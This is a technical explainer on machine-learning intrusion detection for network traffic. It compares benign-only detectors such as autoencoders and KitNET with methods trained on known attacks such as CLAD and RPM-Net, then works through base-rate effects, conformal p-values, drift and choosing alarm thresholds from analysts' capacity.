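Scores added to a finished classifier can use only what that classifier has already learned. An engineer training a new detector must first decide whether it should learn from benign traffic alone or from known attacks as well. Training on benign traffic alone doesn't favour the attacks in a particular dataset, but it doesn't teach the detector which kinds of unusual traffic deserve an alarm. Known attacks help teach this, though a new attack may not resemble them.

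### Reconstruction error

The most common benign-only detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder compresses a flow's features into a shorter vector, and its decoder estimates the original features from that vector. The vector is too short to hold every possible combination of features, so the network relies on patterns in the training traffic. It should therefore make larger errors when reconstructing traffic that breaks those patterns.

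Suppose a detector uses two scaled features, the packets from the client and the packets from the server. In benign traffic they are nearly equal, because each host acknowledges what it receives. An autoencoder that can store only one number does well by storing their average and outputting it twice. The usual score is the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²],

where x_i is a feature, x̂_i is its rebuilt value and n is the number of features.

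| Flow | Input | Rebuilt | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visit | (1.0, 1.2) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.1 |
| Flood that the server ignores | (3.0, −1.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | 2.0 |

No attack appears in training, so the network has no reason to do better on attacks that researchers have catalogued than on new ones.

### KitNET

The best-known example for network traffic comes from Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*. Kitsune is a detector small enough to run on a cheap router, and KitNET is the set of autoencoders inside it. It works on packets rather than finished flows:

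1. For each packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two hosts, such as packet sizes, rates and delays. It computes 23 of them over each of five time windows, from 100 milliseconds to a minute. Older packets count for less, with a weight of 2^(−λt) after t seconds. With λ = 1, a packet from three seconds ago has one eighth of the weight of a new one.
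2. During training, it puts features that rise and fall together into the same group, with a limit on the size of each group.
3. It trains a small autoencoder on each group. The middle layer has about three quarters as many units as there are features in the group.
4. It passes the RMSE of every small autoencoder to a final autoencoder, which learns the usual pattern of errors.
5. The RMSE of the final autoencoder is the anomaly score. The simplest alarm threshold is the largest score seen in training, multiplied by a safety factor.

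The final autoencoder can catch anomalies that a simple sum of the errors would miss. For example, if the errors of two groups normally rise together, a rise in only one of them is unusual even when each error is within its usual range.

KitNET learns from each packet once and then discards it. Splitting the features into 35 groups let a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, process about 5,400 packets a second, compared with 1,000 for a single autoencoder.

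Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network with nine household devices and three PCs. The attacks included scans, floods, a physical wiretap on a cable and an infection with Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. KitNET performed nearly as well as methods that could go through the training data many times, and beat one of them, a Gaussian mixture model, on the wiretap. The wiretap changes the timing of packets but not necessarily their contents, so a signature would have little to match.

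However, the Mirai test was easier than it looked. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compared KitNET on the same recording with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. The rule raises an alarm when the count is below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the packet count in clean traffic and IQR is Q3 − Q1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and KitNET caught 88.2%. Mirai floods this network with packets, and all benign activity seems to stop when the attack begins. The comparison doesn't prove that counting packets would work elsewhere, but it is a good reason to try such a rule before training 35 autoencoders.

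Kitsune also requires clean training traffic. If an intruder is already active during training, the detector learns the intruder's traffic as normal. Mirsky and colleagues consider this requirement practical for camera networks but suggest running a signature-based system alongside Kitsune if the network may already be compromised.

### Attacks that an autoencoder rebuilds well

An attack can keep the patterns of benign traffic and still be far from anything in the training data. In the two-feature example, a huge data theft might have the scaled values (50, 50). The autoencoder stores 50 and outputs (50, 50), so the error is zero, lower than the error on the ordinary web visit.

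Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this happens to every linear autoencoder that has trained successfully. Such a network projects each input onto a flat surface through the training data. It reproduces any input on that surface exactly, and the surface extends forever, so it also reproduces some inputs that are arbitrarily far from the training data. ReLU autoencoders can fail in a similar way because, like ReLU classifiers, they become linear far from the training data.

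KitNET has some protection because its sigmoid units only output values between 0 and 1, and it scales each feature so that the training values cover the same range. If a new value is 5 on that scale, the rebuilt value cannot exceed 1, so the error on that feature is at least 4.

Bouman and Heskes found that when benign data form two clusters, an autoencoder with sigmoid units can still rebuild inputs that fall between them. For an autoencoder trained on images of the digits 0 and 1, they constructed a mixture of the two digits with a reconstruction error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61. An attack whose features lie between those of a nightly backup and a name lookup might therefore get a low anomaly score.

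Whether these failures appeared depended on the random starting point of training and the choice of digits, and an autoencoder can appear to work well despite having them. Bouman and Heskes recommend checking for inputs that are far from the training data but still rebuilt well before trusting the detector. In a large neural network, an optimisation program can find them by adjusting an artificial input to lower its reconstruction error. An engineer who finds such inputs still has to judge whether any real attack could produce them.

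### One-class boundaries and isolation forests

Other benign-only methods learn a boundary around the training data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary that encloses most benign flows and flags any flow outside it. Deep SVDD trains a network f to map benign flows close to a centre c, then uses the squared distance ‖f(x) − c‖² as the anomaly score.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random feature values until each flow is separated from the rest. Suppose nine flows have sizes between 1 and 10 and a tenth has size 100. The first random cut, between 1 and 100, has a 91% chance of isolating the largest flow, while a flow of size 5 needs several cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts over many random trees and gives a high score to flows that need few. It scores new flows using the cuts made in training, so a flow of size 1,000 scores no higher than one of size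 100.

All these methods assume that benign traffic will keep the patterns it had in training and that attacks will break them. New video-call software can also break those patterns on its first day and set off false alarms. Mirsky and colleagues' tests were too short to provide much evidence about this problem. Each used the first million packets for training, which took between 8 and 52 minutes, and the rest of the recording lasted at most 75 minutes.

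### Using known attacks as contrast

An autoencoder weights every deviation equally, including those that attacks never produce. Training on known attacks can teach a detector which deviations matter, but the detector may learn to recognise only those attacks.

Wilkie and colleagues try to avoid this with a method called CLAD, short for Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection. A contrastive method trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. CLAD turns each flow into an embedding z of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. It measures the distance between two embeddings as

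d(z, z′) = (1 − z · z′) / 2,

which is 0 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 at a right angle and 1 if they are opposite. The loss for a benign flow i is

average over other benign flows p of d(z_i, z_p)² + average over attacks n of [1 − d(z_i, z_n)]²,

and training minimises its average over all benign flows in a batch. Suppose a batch has one other benign flow, 60° away, and one attack, 90° away. The distances are 0.25 and 0.5, so the loss is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. It falls to zero if the benign flows coincide and the attack moves to the opposite side of the sphere.

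This loss is based on the likelihood ratio. Wilkie and colleagues assume that benign embeddings and attack embeddings each follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on a sphere, with a peak in one direction. They train the network to make benign flows much more probable under the benign distribution than under the attack distribution, so known attacks substitute for the missing p_A. The final loss squares the distances, which puts more weight on badly placed flows, but it no longer exactly equals the logarithm of the ratio.

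After training, the detector averages the benign embeddings and rescales the average to length 1 to get a central direction μ. A new flow with embedding z gets the score −z · μ, and a high score raises an alarm.

Wilkie and colleagues argue that CLAD learns the distribution of benign traffic only, because every term in the loss starts from a benign flow. No term compares two attacks, but training still tends to gather the known attacks together, because only one point is opposite the benign centre. CLAD's advantage is that it can detect an unseen attack that lands farther from the benign centre than benign flows do, even if it isn't near the known attacks.

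The nearest-neighbour score worked well on an ordinary classifier but works poorly on this network. In a validation test, it had an AUROC of only 0.645, compared with 0.9996 for distance to the benign centre.

### The Lycos2017 experiment

Wilkie and colleagues tested CLAD on Lycos2017, a corrected version of the popular CIC-IDS2017 dataset. The original contains five days of traffic on a test network, where four machines attacked ten others. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found 34 miscalculated features in its flow records. The software that produced the records had also split single connections into several flows, some labelled benign and others labelled as attacks. To create Lycos2017, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues extracted the features again from the original packets.

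The corrected dataset has about 1.8 million flows, more than a million of them benign. Wilkie and colleagues split each class evenly between the training and test sets, except for SQL injection and Heartbleed, which appear only in the test set. Heartbleed exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory.

The methods compared with CLAD included six trained only on benign traffic and three trained on both benign traffic and known attacks. DUAD is an autoencoder that repeatedly clusters its training data to remove outliers, and DAE-LR is an autoencoder that keeps the compressed benign vectors close together. RENOIR trains one autoencoder on benign traffic and another on attacks. The Siamese network is an older contrastive method that treats all classes alike. The table gives the AUROC against benign traffic, averaged over 20 training runs. The last column gives the average share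 of benign flows flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of a held-out attack's flows.

| Method | 11 known attacks | Heartbleed | SQL injection | Held-out average | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.5% |
| *Benign traffic only* | | | | | |
| DUAD | 0.935 | 0.987 | 0.884 | 0.936 | 11.9% |
| DAE-LR | 0.911 | 0.9998 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 17.2% |
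| Plain autoencoder | 0.857 | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.841 | 18.5% |
| One-class SVM | 0.812 | 0.993 | 0.745 | 0.869 | 17.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.736 | 0.986 | 0.718 | 0.852 | 34.8% |
| Isolation forest | 0.768 | 0.955 | 0.722 | 0.838 | 38.4% |
| *Benign traffic and known attacks* | | | | | |
| RENOIR | 0.9998 | 0.781 | 0.992 | 0.886 | 18.3% |
| Siamese network | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.997 | 0.845 | 16.6% |
| Ordinary neural classifier | 0.9996 | 0.072 | 0.996 | 0.534 | 50.0% |

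On the held-out attacks, CLAD's average AUROC was about 0.061 higher than that of DUAD, the best alternative. On known attacks, its lead over RENOIR was only 0.000065.

The averages hide a large difference in results between the two held-out attacks. Every benign-only method detected Heartbleed well and did much worse on SQL injection. The other methods trained on known attacks did the reverse. The ordinary classifier's AUROC of 0.072 on Heartbleed means it usually rated the attack as more benign than real benign traffic.

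The attack schedule suggests a reason. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page, the SQL injection ran from 10:40 to 10:42 one morning. Two other web attacks, both in the training data, ran earlier that morning from the same machine against the same server, so a detector trained on them had already learned from similar traffic. The training data had no attack that similar to Heartbleed, but Heartbleed evidently looked very different from benign traffic.

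CLAD was the only method to do well on both attacks, which supports using known attacks as contrast. But two attacks are a small sample, and each took place only once, so the gain might be quite different for the next attack. DAE-LR did better than CLAD on Heartbleed, catching 95% of it while flagging 0.08% of benign flows, compared with 0.7% for CLAD.

### Would CLAD flag new benign traffic?

We cannot answer this question from the experiment, because the benign flows in the test set came from the same machines and the same five days as those in the training set. CLAD's low false alarm rate was therefore measured only on familiar benign traffic.

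Training on attacks could help or hurt when benign traffic changes. If traffic from new video-call software differs from old traffic only in ways that never helped identify an attack, CLAD may have learned to ignore the difference, and would then raise fewer false alarms than an autoencoder. But if a new backup program makes many short logins in quick succession, its traffic could resemble password guessing, and CLAD would then place it close to the attacks.

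The margin between benign traffic and new attacks may also be small. In a separate analysis, Wilkie and colleagues withheld two more attack classes and measured how far each kind of traffic lay from the benign centre. Converted to angles, the average distances were about 5° for benign flows, 157° for known attacks and 17° for the withheld attacks. CLAD could still separate the withheld attacks because most benign flows were tightly packed. A new kind of benign traffic 17° from the centre would look equally suspicious.

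To measure false alarms on unfamiliar benign traffic, an engineer could leave one benign activity out of training, such as all backups or all traffic from one application, and count how much of it the detector flags. Running the same test on an autoencoder trained only on normal traffic would show whether training on known attacks had reduced the false alarms.

### When known attacks mislead the detector

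CLAD depends on the assumption that new attacks differ from benign traffic in at least some of the ways known attacks do. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested this assumption on other kinds of data by comparing Deep SVDD, trained on normal data only, with Deep SAD, a version that also uses labelled anomalies.

Ye and colleagues tested Deep SAD on a dataset of mobile phone frequency misuse, giving it labelled examples of one class that resembled normal use. The detection rate for that class and a closely related one rose from almost zero to over 93%. But the rate for two unrelated classes fell by more than 50%, so the labelled anomalies had made the detector worse at finding some new ones.

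Labelled anomalies that looked very different from normal data did little harm. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to normal data change the scores more, and unevenly. Mixing two classes of labelled anomaly usually helped, but in a test on pictures of clothing it still reduced detection of trousers, which looked unlike either class.

The labelled anomalies may also share an accidental feature. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier trained on blue digits as anomalies learned to flag blue and did not generalise to other colours. Something similar could happen if the attacks came from a public dataset and the benign flows from the company's own network. The detector might learn to tell the two networks apart, and would then miss attacks inside the company because they look like company traffic. It is therefore safest to train on known attacks that were recorded or simulated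 on the network the detector will protect.

### Separate spheres for each class

CLAD flags flows that look hostile but doesn't identify the type of attack. Wilkie and colleagues extended it to do both in CLOSR, which gives each known class its own sphere. On the port-scan sphere, port scans gather around one direction and all other flows move to the opposite side. CLOSR computes a cosine between a new flow and the centre of each class, which is close to 1 if the flow points towards the centre and close to −1 if it points the opposite way. It then labels the flow with the class that has the highest cosine.

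If an unseen attack lands at a random place on each sphere, its cosines should be close to zero, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles. CLOSR therefore uses the score

s = −Σ_c P_c cos_c²,

where P_c is the probability of class c after applying softmax to the cosines. With three classes, a familiar port scan might have cosines of 0.95, −0.9 and −0.9, which give a score of −0.88. Cosines of 0.1, 0.05 and −0.1 give −0.007. CLOSR labels a flow unknown if its score is above a threshold between those values.

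But unseen attacks don't necessarily land at random. The 17° angle in the CLAD analysis is far from a right angle. Wilkie and colleagues found that unseen attacks spread over more dimensions than known traffic, which partly supports their assumption, but a new attack that resembles a known one may still land close to the known attack's centre.

CLOSR nevertheless separated the held-out attacks from known traffic well on Lycos2017, with an AUROC of 0.974. Its OpenAUC, the product of AUROC and accuracy on known classes (0.995), was 0.969, about 0.171 above the next best method. But its precision on known classes was 0.82, compared with 0.97 for that method, so an operator may want a different model to name the known attacks.

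### Leaving space between the classes

RPM-Net, the open-set classifier from Zhang and colleagues, also learns a region for each known class but keeps all of them in one space. For each class k it learns a "reciprocal point" P^k, which represents what the class is not. Training pushes the class away from that point, so known classes end up around the edge and leave the centre for unknown traffic. The distance from an embedding z to the point is

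d(z, P^k) = ‖z − P^k‖² / m − cos(z, P^k),

where m is the length of the embedding. The classifier chooses the class with the largest distance, and rejects the flow as unknown if even that distance is below a threshold.

Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, the reciprocal point of benign traffic is (−1, 0) and that of port scans is (1, 0):

| Embedding of the flow | Distance for benign | Distance for port scan | Result with a threshold of 4 |
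|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 1 | Benign |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.625 | Unknown |
| (30, 0) | 481.5 | 419.5 | Benign |

An additional penalty keeps training flows within a learned distance of their class's reciprocal point, but it doesn't limit new flows, so the last row is a weakness. Because RPM-Net uses ReLU units, the confidence its rule assigns, like softmax confidence, can increase as a flow's byte count grows. A simple remedy would be to reject flows that are too far out as well as those near the centre.

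RPM-Net and the extreme value machine tied in AUROC on CICIDS2017, but RPM-Net had a much larger area under the precision–recall curve for unknown traffic, at 0.652 compared with 0.297. This measure averages precision over different detection rates, so a method scores badly if many of the flows it ranks as most suspicious are known traffic. On UNSW-NB15 the two methods were much closer, at 0.856 for RPM-Net and 0.832 for the extreme value machine.

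A more established design, Deep Open Classification, gives each known class its own yes-or-no output. Unlike softmax probabilities, these outputs can all be low at once. Soltani, Ousat and colleagues improved the design in *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks* (2021) by adding training examples that belong to none of the known classes. They point out that traffic rejected by every class may still be harmless, such as the surge in traffic to a university's servers when students register for a new semester.

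A detector can model benign traffic as several clusters. Farrukh, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Unknown Attacks in IoT Environments*, divided benign packets into seven clusters and trained a network to recognise each one. They then trained a second set of classifiers on the seven resulting probabilities for benign packets and nine known attacks. The system detected 88% of packets from five unseen attack classes. Three of those classes were denial-of-service attacks, and the training data still included related attacks, so the result is stronger evidence that the system can detect new variants than that it can detect wholly new types of attack.

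All these classifiers assume that unseen attacks fall outside the regions of known classes. New benign traffic can fall outside them too.

### An anomaly detector beside a classifier

An engineer can also train an anomaly detector on benign traffic and a separate classifier on known classes. In the version that came second to CLOSR on Lycos2017, an autoencoder flags unfamiliar flows and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) labels the rest. This combination had an accuracy of 0.997 on known classes but an AUROC of only 0.801 for separating unseen attacks from known traffic.

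The anomaly detector and the classifier can run in sequence or in parallel. Suppose the anomaly detector flags 80% of password-guessing flows and the classifier recognises 99%. If the classifier checks only the flows that the anomaly detector flags, the system can catch at most 80%. If both check every flow and either can raise an alarm, the system catches at least 99%, but it also raises both models' false alarms. The parallel design is usually better for known attacks, because the classifier can catch those that an autoencoder misses because it reconstructs them well.

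Separate models are also easier to maintain. The engineer can retrain the autoencoder after a software update without changing the labels that analysts rely on, or replace one model when a better one appears. Wilkie and colleagues got their best OpenAUC, 0.972, by using CLOSR to find unknown traffic and a Siamese network to label the rest. The design depends on at least one of the two models detecting a new attack, so it works best when they miss different attacks.

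### Matching the training data to the network

Benign-only training suits a network of cameras, sensors or factory controllers. These devices repeat a few activities and rarely get new software, so their past traffic is a good guide to their future traffic. The engineer should start with a packet-count rule and add an autoencoder if it catches attacks that the rule misses. An organisation without labelled attacks also has to train on benign traffic alone.

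An office network has far more varied traffic, so an autoencoder alone would probably raise too many alarms. If the security team has recent examples of several different attacks on its own network, CLAD is worth trying. The Heartbleed results and those of Ye and colleagues are good reasons to also run a detector trained only on benign traffic, with a strict threshold, for attacks that look nothing like the known ones.

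An open-set classifier such as RPM-Net or CLOSR is most useful to a large security team that handles different types of attack differently and has many labelled examples of each type. An organisation that already trusts its classifier or signature system can keep it and add an anomaly detector.

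## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A detector needs a threshold whichever score it uses, and that threshold determines how many alarms analysts receive. Nearly all traffic on most networks is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of the hostile ones:

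| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Attack flows caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500,000 | 90 | 0.02% |
| 0.19% | about 19,000 | 90 | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Researchers often compare detectors at a rate of 5%, and 0.19% is the published rate of one zero-day detector. With π for the base rate, here 0.00001, Bayes' rule gives

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR],

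where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Half of the alarms are real only when the false positive rate is about as small as π × TPR, or 0.0009% in this example. Catching more attacks hardly helps. At a false positive rate of 0.19%, a detector that caught all 100 hostile flows would raise precision from 0.47% to 0.52%, whereas halving the false positive rate would almost double it.

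CLAD's false positive rate of 0.5% in the Lycos2017 experiment would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day on this network.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument using the example of a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. If a detector catches 70% of intrusions and flags 0.001% of harmless events, 58% of its alarms are real. If it flags 0.1% of harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of its alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion.

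Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such a system. He had no experiments on security analysts, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. This is weak evidence about security teams. Analysts who can dismiss an alarm in ten seconds will probably tolerate lower precision than analysts who need an hour.

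When Axelsson compared published test results with his target, the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while a few other systems came close to the target. Some of the better results came from an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that evaluation, detection fell sharply on new attacks, but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected false alarms stayed low because the harmless background traffic was the same in training and testing. CLAD's low false alarm rate has a similar weakness.

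### Counting incidents instead of flows

A false positive rate means little unless the unit being counted is stated. In Axelsson's office, a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day if the unit were a single record, but only 100 if it were a ten-record event. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis" problem, because a designer has to decide how much data a detector may examine before it counts as having missed an attack.

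Analysts usually investigate incidents, such as all of one machine's alarms on one day. Suppose the 10 million flows come from 5,000 machines with 2,000 flows each, and the 100 hostile flows belong to four attacks on different machines. At a false positive rate of 0.19%, the effect of grouping depends on where the 19,000 false alarms fall:

| How the false alarms fall | Incidents a day | Precision by incident |
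|---|---|---|
| All on 150 machines with an unusual backup program | 154 | 2.6% |
| At random across all machines | about 4,900 | 0.08% |

Grouping improves precision in the first case but makes it worse in the second, where 98% of machines have at least one false alarm.

The engineer could open an incident only when a machine has at least 12 alarms in a day. If false alarms fall at random, about three machines a day reach that number by chance. An attack with 25 flows would normally trigger 22 or 23 alarms, enough to open an incident, but an attack with only three flows would almost always leave the machine below 12. The backup machines would still trigger incidents, because they average more than 120 false alarms each.

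Grouping also changes the detection rate. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 hostile flows may have found most of the flows in every attack, or it may have caught every flow in three attacks of 30 flows each and missed a fourth attack of 10 flows, which is a quarter of the attacks.

Another way to use several alarms is to wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. At a false positive rate of 0.19%, one alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9 / 0.0019, or about 474, which raises the probability from 0.001% to 0.5%. A second, independent alarm about the same activity would raise it to 69%. But false alarms from one machine are rarely independent. If a backup program triggers an alarm tonight, it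 will probably trigger another tomorrow for the same reason.

### Conformal p-values

An engineer who knows the exact distribution of benign scores can calculate a threshold for any false positive rate. Real scores rarely follow a convenient distribution, so conformal p-values compare each new score with the scores of real benign flows:

1. Set aside n benign flows that the model did not train on. These are the reference set.
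2. Compute the novelty score of every reference flow, and the score s of the new flow.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of reference scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen level α.

For example, if three of 999 reference flows score at least as high as the new one, then p = 4 / 1,000 = 0.004. The new flow would raise an alarm at α = 1% but not at α = 0.1%.

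The method guarantees that a benign flow raises an alarm with probability at most α, provided that it is exchangeable with the reference flows. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the n reference flows and the new flow is equally likely, so the new flow is equally likely to take any rank. With 999 reference flows, its chance of ranking among the ten strangest is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores.

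Low false positive rates require large reference sets. With n reference flows, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so α = 0.001% needs at least 99,999 flows. The guarantee also holds only on average over the reference sets the engineer might have drawn, so the true false positive rate for a particular set can exceed α. With 999 flows and α = 0.1%, the detector raises an alarm only when a flow scores higher than every reference flow, and there is a 14% chance that the true false positive rate is more than double the target. With 99,999 flows and the same α, the true rate would usually lie between 0.08% and 0.12%.

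Conformal p-values control false alarms but do not make a score better at finding attacks. The guarantee holds even if the score is a random number. With a single reference set, a higher score never gives a higher p-value, so the flows stay in the same order apart from ties. If the score is low softmax confidence, the SYN flood still looks more familiar than the web visit.

### Transcend and Transcendent

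*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) uses p-values to decide when to stop trusting a malware classifier. After the classifier labels an app as harmless or malicious, Transcend compares the app with earlier apps of that class. The p-value is the share of those earlier apps that fit the class no better than the new app does. If it is below a threshold for the class, Transcend rejects the classifier's decision, and analysts can examine the app. A rejection means that the label is doubtful, not that the app is malicious.

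In one test, Jordaney and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2010 to 2012 and applied it to 9,000 apps from a partly newer collection. Half of the apps were malicious, and the classifier caught only 36% of those. Transcend rejected 2,627 of the classifier's decisions, 2,386 of them on malicious apps. Among the decisions Transcend kept, the classifier caught 76% of the malware.

The classifier caught 1,610 malicious apps both before and after rejection. The percentage caught rose only because Transcend removed most of the missed malware from the total. The organisation therefore benefits only if somebody examines the rejected apps, which were 29% of the test set.

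Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, point out that combining two separate collections probably made the drift easier to detect than it would be in practice. The original method also trained a new classifier for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years on one processor for their own Android data.

Their successor, Transcendent, offers three versions that need less computation. One divides the training apps into ten batches, holds out each batch in turn, and pools the resulting p-values. Another splits the training data once, using one part to train the classifier and the other as the reference set. The last trains ten classifiers, each with its own reference set, and accepts a decision only if most of them do.

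Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated these versions on apps from 2014, then tested them on the next four years. The full dataset had 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps. They chose thresholds that gave the highest F-measure on accepted decisions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. The table gives the F-measure over the 48 test months:

| Version | Processor time | No rejection | Accepted decisions, using p-values | Accepted decisions, using classifier probabilities |
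|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pooled batches | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Single split | 12 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten classifiers with a vote | about 36 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Barbero and colleagues argue that p-values work better than probabilities because p-values have statistical support. But they derived the p-values from each app's distance to the classifier's decision boundary, and the probabilities should rank apps with the same label in much the same order as the p-values do. The advantage may therefore come mainly from better-placed thresholds. On PDF malware, which drifted much less, thresholds on probabilities worked far better than they had on Android apps.

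For the first two versions, the F-measure on rejected decisions was zero, which means the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have got every rejected app wrong, but this does not follow, because the F-measure ignores harmless apps correctly labeled harmless. The result is still good, because the rejections lost no correct detections of malware.

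Rejections began close to the calibration rate and rose each year, averaging about 26 apps a day. Barbero and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. They recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier needs retraining. An operator with less labeling capacity can instead minimize rejections while keeping the F-measure above 0.8 during calibration. In their test, this setting kept rejections below 10%, but the classifier made more mistakes as the apps drifted.

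Transcendent suits network classifiers that have labelled attack classes. Han and colleagues note that it needs non-trivial changes to work with detectors trained only on benign traffic. Their system, OWAD, calibrates a detector's outputs to test whether the whole distribution has shifted.

### How drift changes the false alarm rate

When benign traffic drifts, new flows are no longer exchangeable with the reference set, and the conformal guarantee fails. Suppose benign scores follow the standard normal distribution N(0,1) when the engineer sets the threshold, then rise by one standard deviation to N(1,1):

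| Intended false positive rate | Threshold | Rate after drift | False alarms a day, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 26% | 500,000 → 2.6 million |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 1.8% | 10,000 → 183,000 |
| 0.001% | 4.265 | 0.055% | 100 → about 5,500 |

The strictest threshold still gives the fewest false alarms, but its false alarm rate grows the most, by a factor of 55 compared with 5 for the loosest. If the detector continues to catch 90 hostile flows a day at the strictest threshold, its precision falls from 47% to 1.6%.

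A change in a small part of the traffic can also raise the false alarm rate. If an update shifts the scores of 5% of benign flows to N(2,1), a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign flows flags about 0.8%.

Replacing the reference set with recent traffic can correct the threshold for drift, but the detector may then miss more attacks. If all benign scores have risen by one, the 0.1% threshold rises from 3.09 to 4.09, which restores the original number of false alarms. If attack scores still follow N(5,1), the share of attacks caught falls from 97% to 82%. Recent traffic may also contain attacks that nobody has noticed. Their high scores would push the threshold up further and make similar attacks harder to detect.

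In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested how well thresholds based on recent data keep to a quota. At the start of each month, they used unlabelled scores from earlier months to choose a threshold that should send a fixed number of Android apps to analysts, and they kept it until the month ended.

On Barbero and colleagues' dataset, with a quota of 50 apps a month, a simple linear classifier called Drebin sent analysts an average of 14 too few. CADE, a neural network that gathers each class into a tight cluster, sent 514 too many when it used softmax confidence as its score. With a quota of 400, it sent an average of 3,375 too many a month. On two other datasets, CADE sent analysts no apps when it used its own distance score and a quota of 50.

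With the quota of 50, rejection also improved the F-measure of the remaining decisions in 89% of months for Drebin but in only 1% for CADE with softmax confidence. An operator should therefore check whether analysts are receiving useful cases, as well as the right number of them. Herzog and colleagues did not test Transcendent's rejection method.

### The best score depends on the threshold

*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect unfamiliar traffic and found that the best method depended on the rejection rate, which controls how readily a classifier treats traffic as unknown. Raising this rate from 10% to 30% improved the true detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate could rise by less than 10%.

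Their experiments were on traffic classification, where a system can automatically label rejected flows "other". Analysts could not investigate every rejected flow, since 10% of the example network's traffic is a million flows a day. But the change in ranking matters for attack detection too, because researchers often compare scores at thresholds that no security team could use.

Two invented detectors show how this happens. Detector A gives half of all attacks a higher score than any benign flow and scores the other half no differently from benign traffic. Detector B never gives an attack an extreme score, but places attacks evenly among the most suspicious half of benign flows. Both have an AUROC of 0.75:

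| False positive rate | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

A security team would want A, although B is better at the loosest threshold. Similarly, nearest-neighbour distance had the best average at a 5% false alarm rate in Corsini and Yang's experiment, but an engineer should repeat the comparison at the much lower rate the company will use.

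### From analysts' time to a threshold

The most practical way to choose a threshold is to start with the number of alarms that analysts can read:

1. **Count the available time.** Two analysts who each spend four hours a day on alarms, at six minutes per alarm, can check 80. If the signature system needs 30 of those places, 50 remain for the novelty detector.
2. **Convert incidents to flows.** If past false alarms averaged 20 flows per incident, 50 incidents correspond to 1,000 flagged flows. Out of 10 million flows, this is a false positive rate of 0.01%. Without grouping, the limit would be 50 flows, or 0.0005%.
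3. **Find the threshold.** Score a million recent benign flows that the model did not train on, and place the threshold just below the 100th-highest score.
4. **Measure detection.** Apply that threshold to attack classes left out of training and record the share of each that the detector catches, by flow and by incident.
5. **Replay earlier traffic.** Apply the same threshold to each day of the past few months and count the incidents. If busy days produce 200, either raise the threshold or decide in advance which alarms analysts will skip.

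The fourth step can be disappointing. Suppose benign scores follow N(0,1) and attack scores follow N(4,1), which gives an excellent AUROC of 0.998:

| False positive rate | Threshold | Attack flows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 61% |
| 0.0005% | 4.417 | 34% |

With grouping, the team can afford to catch 61% of attack flows. Without it, the same detector catches only about a third.

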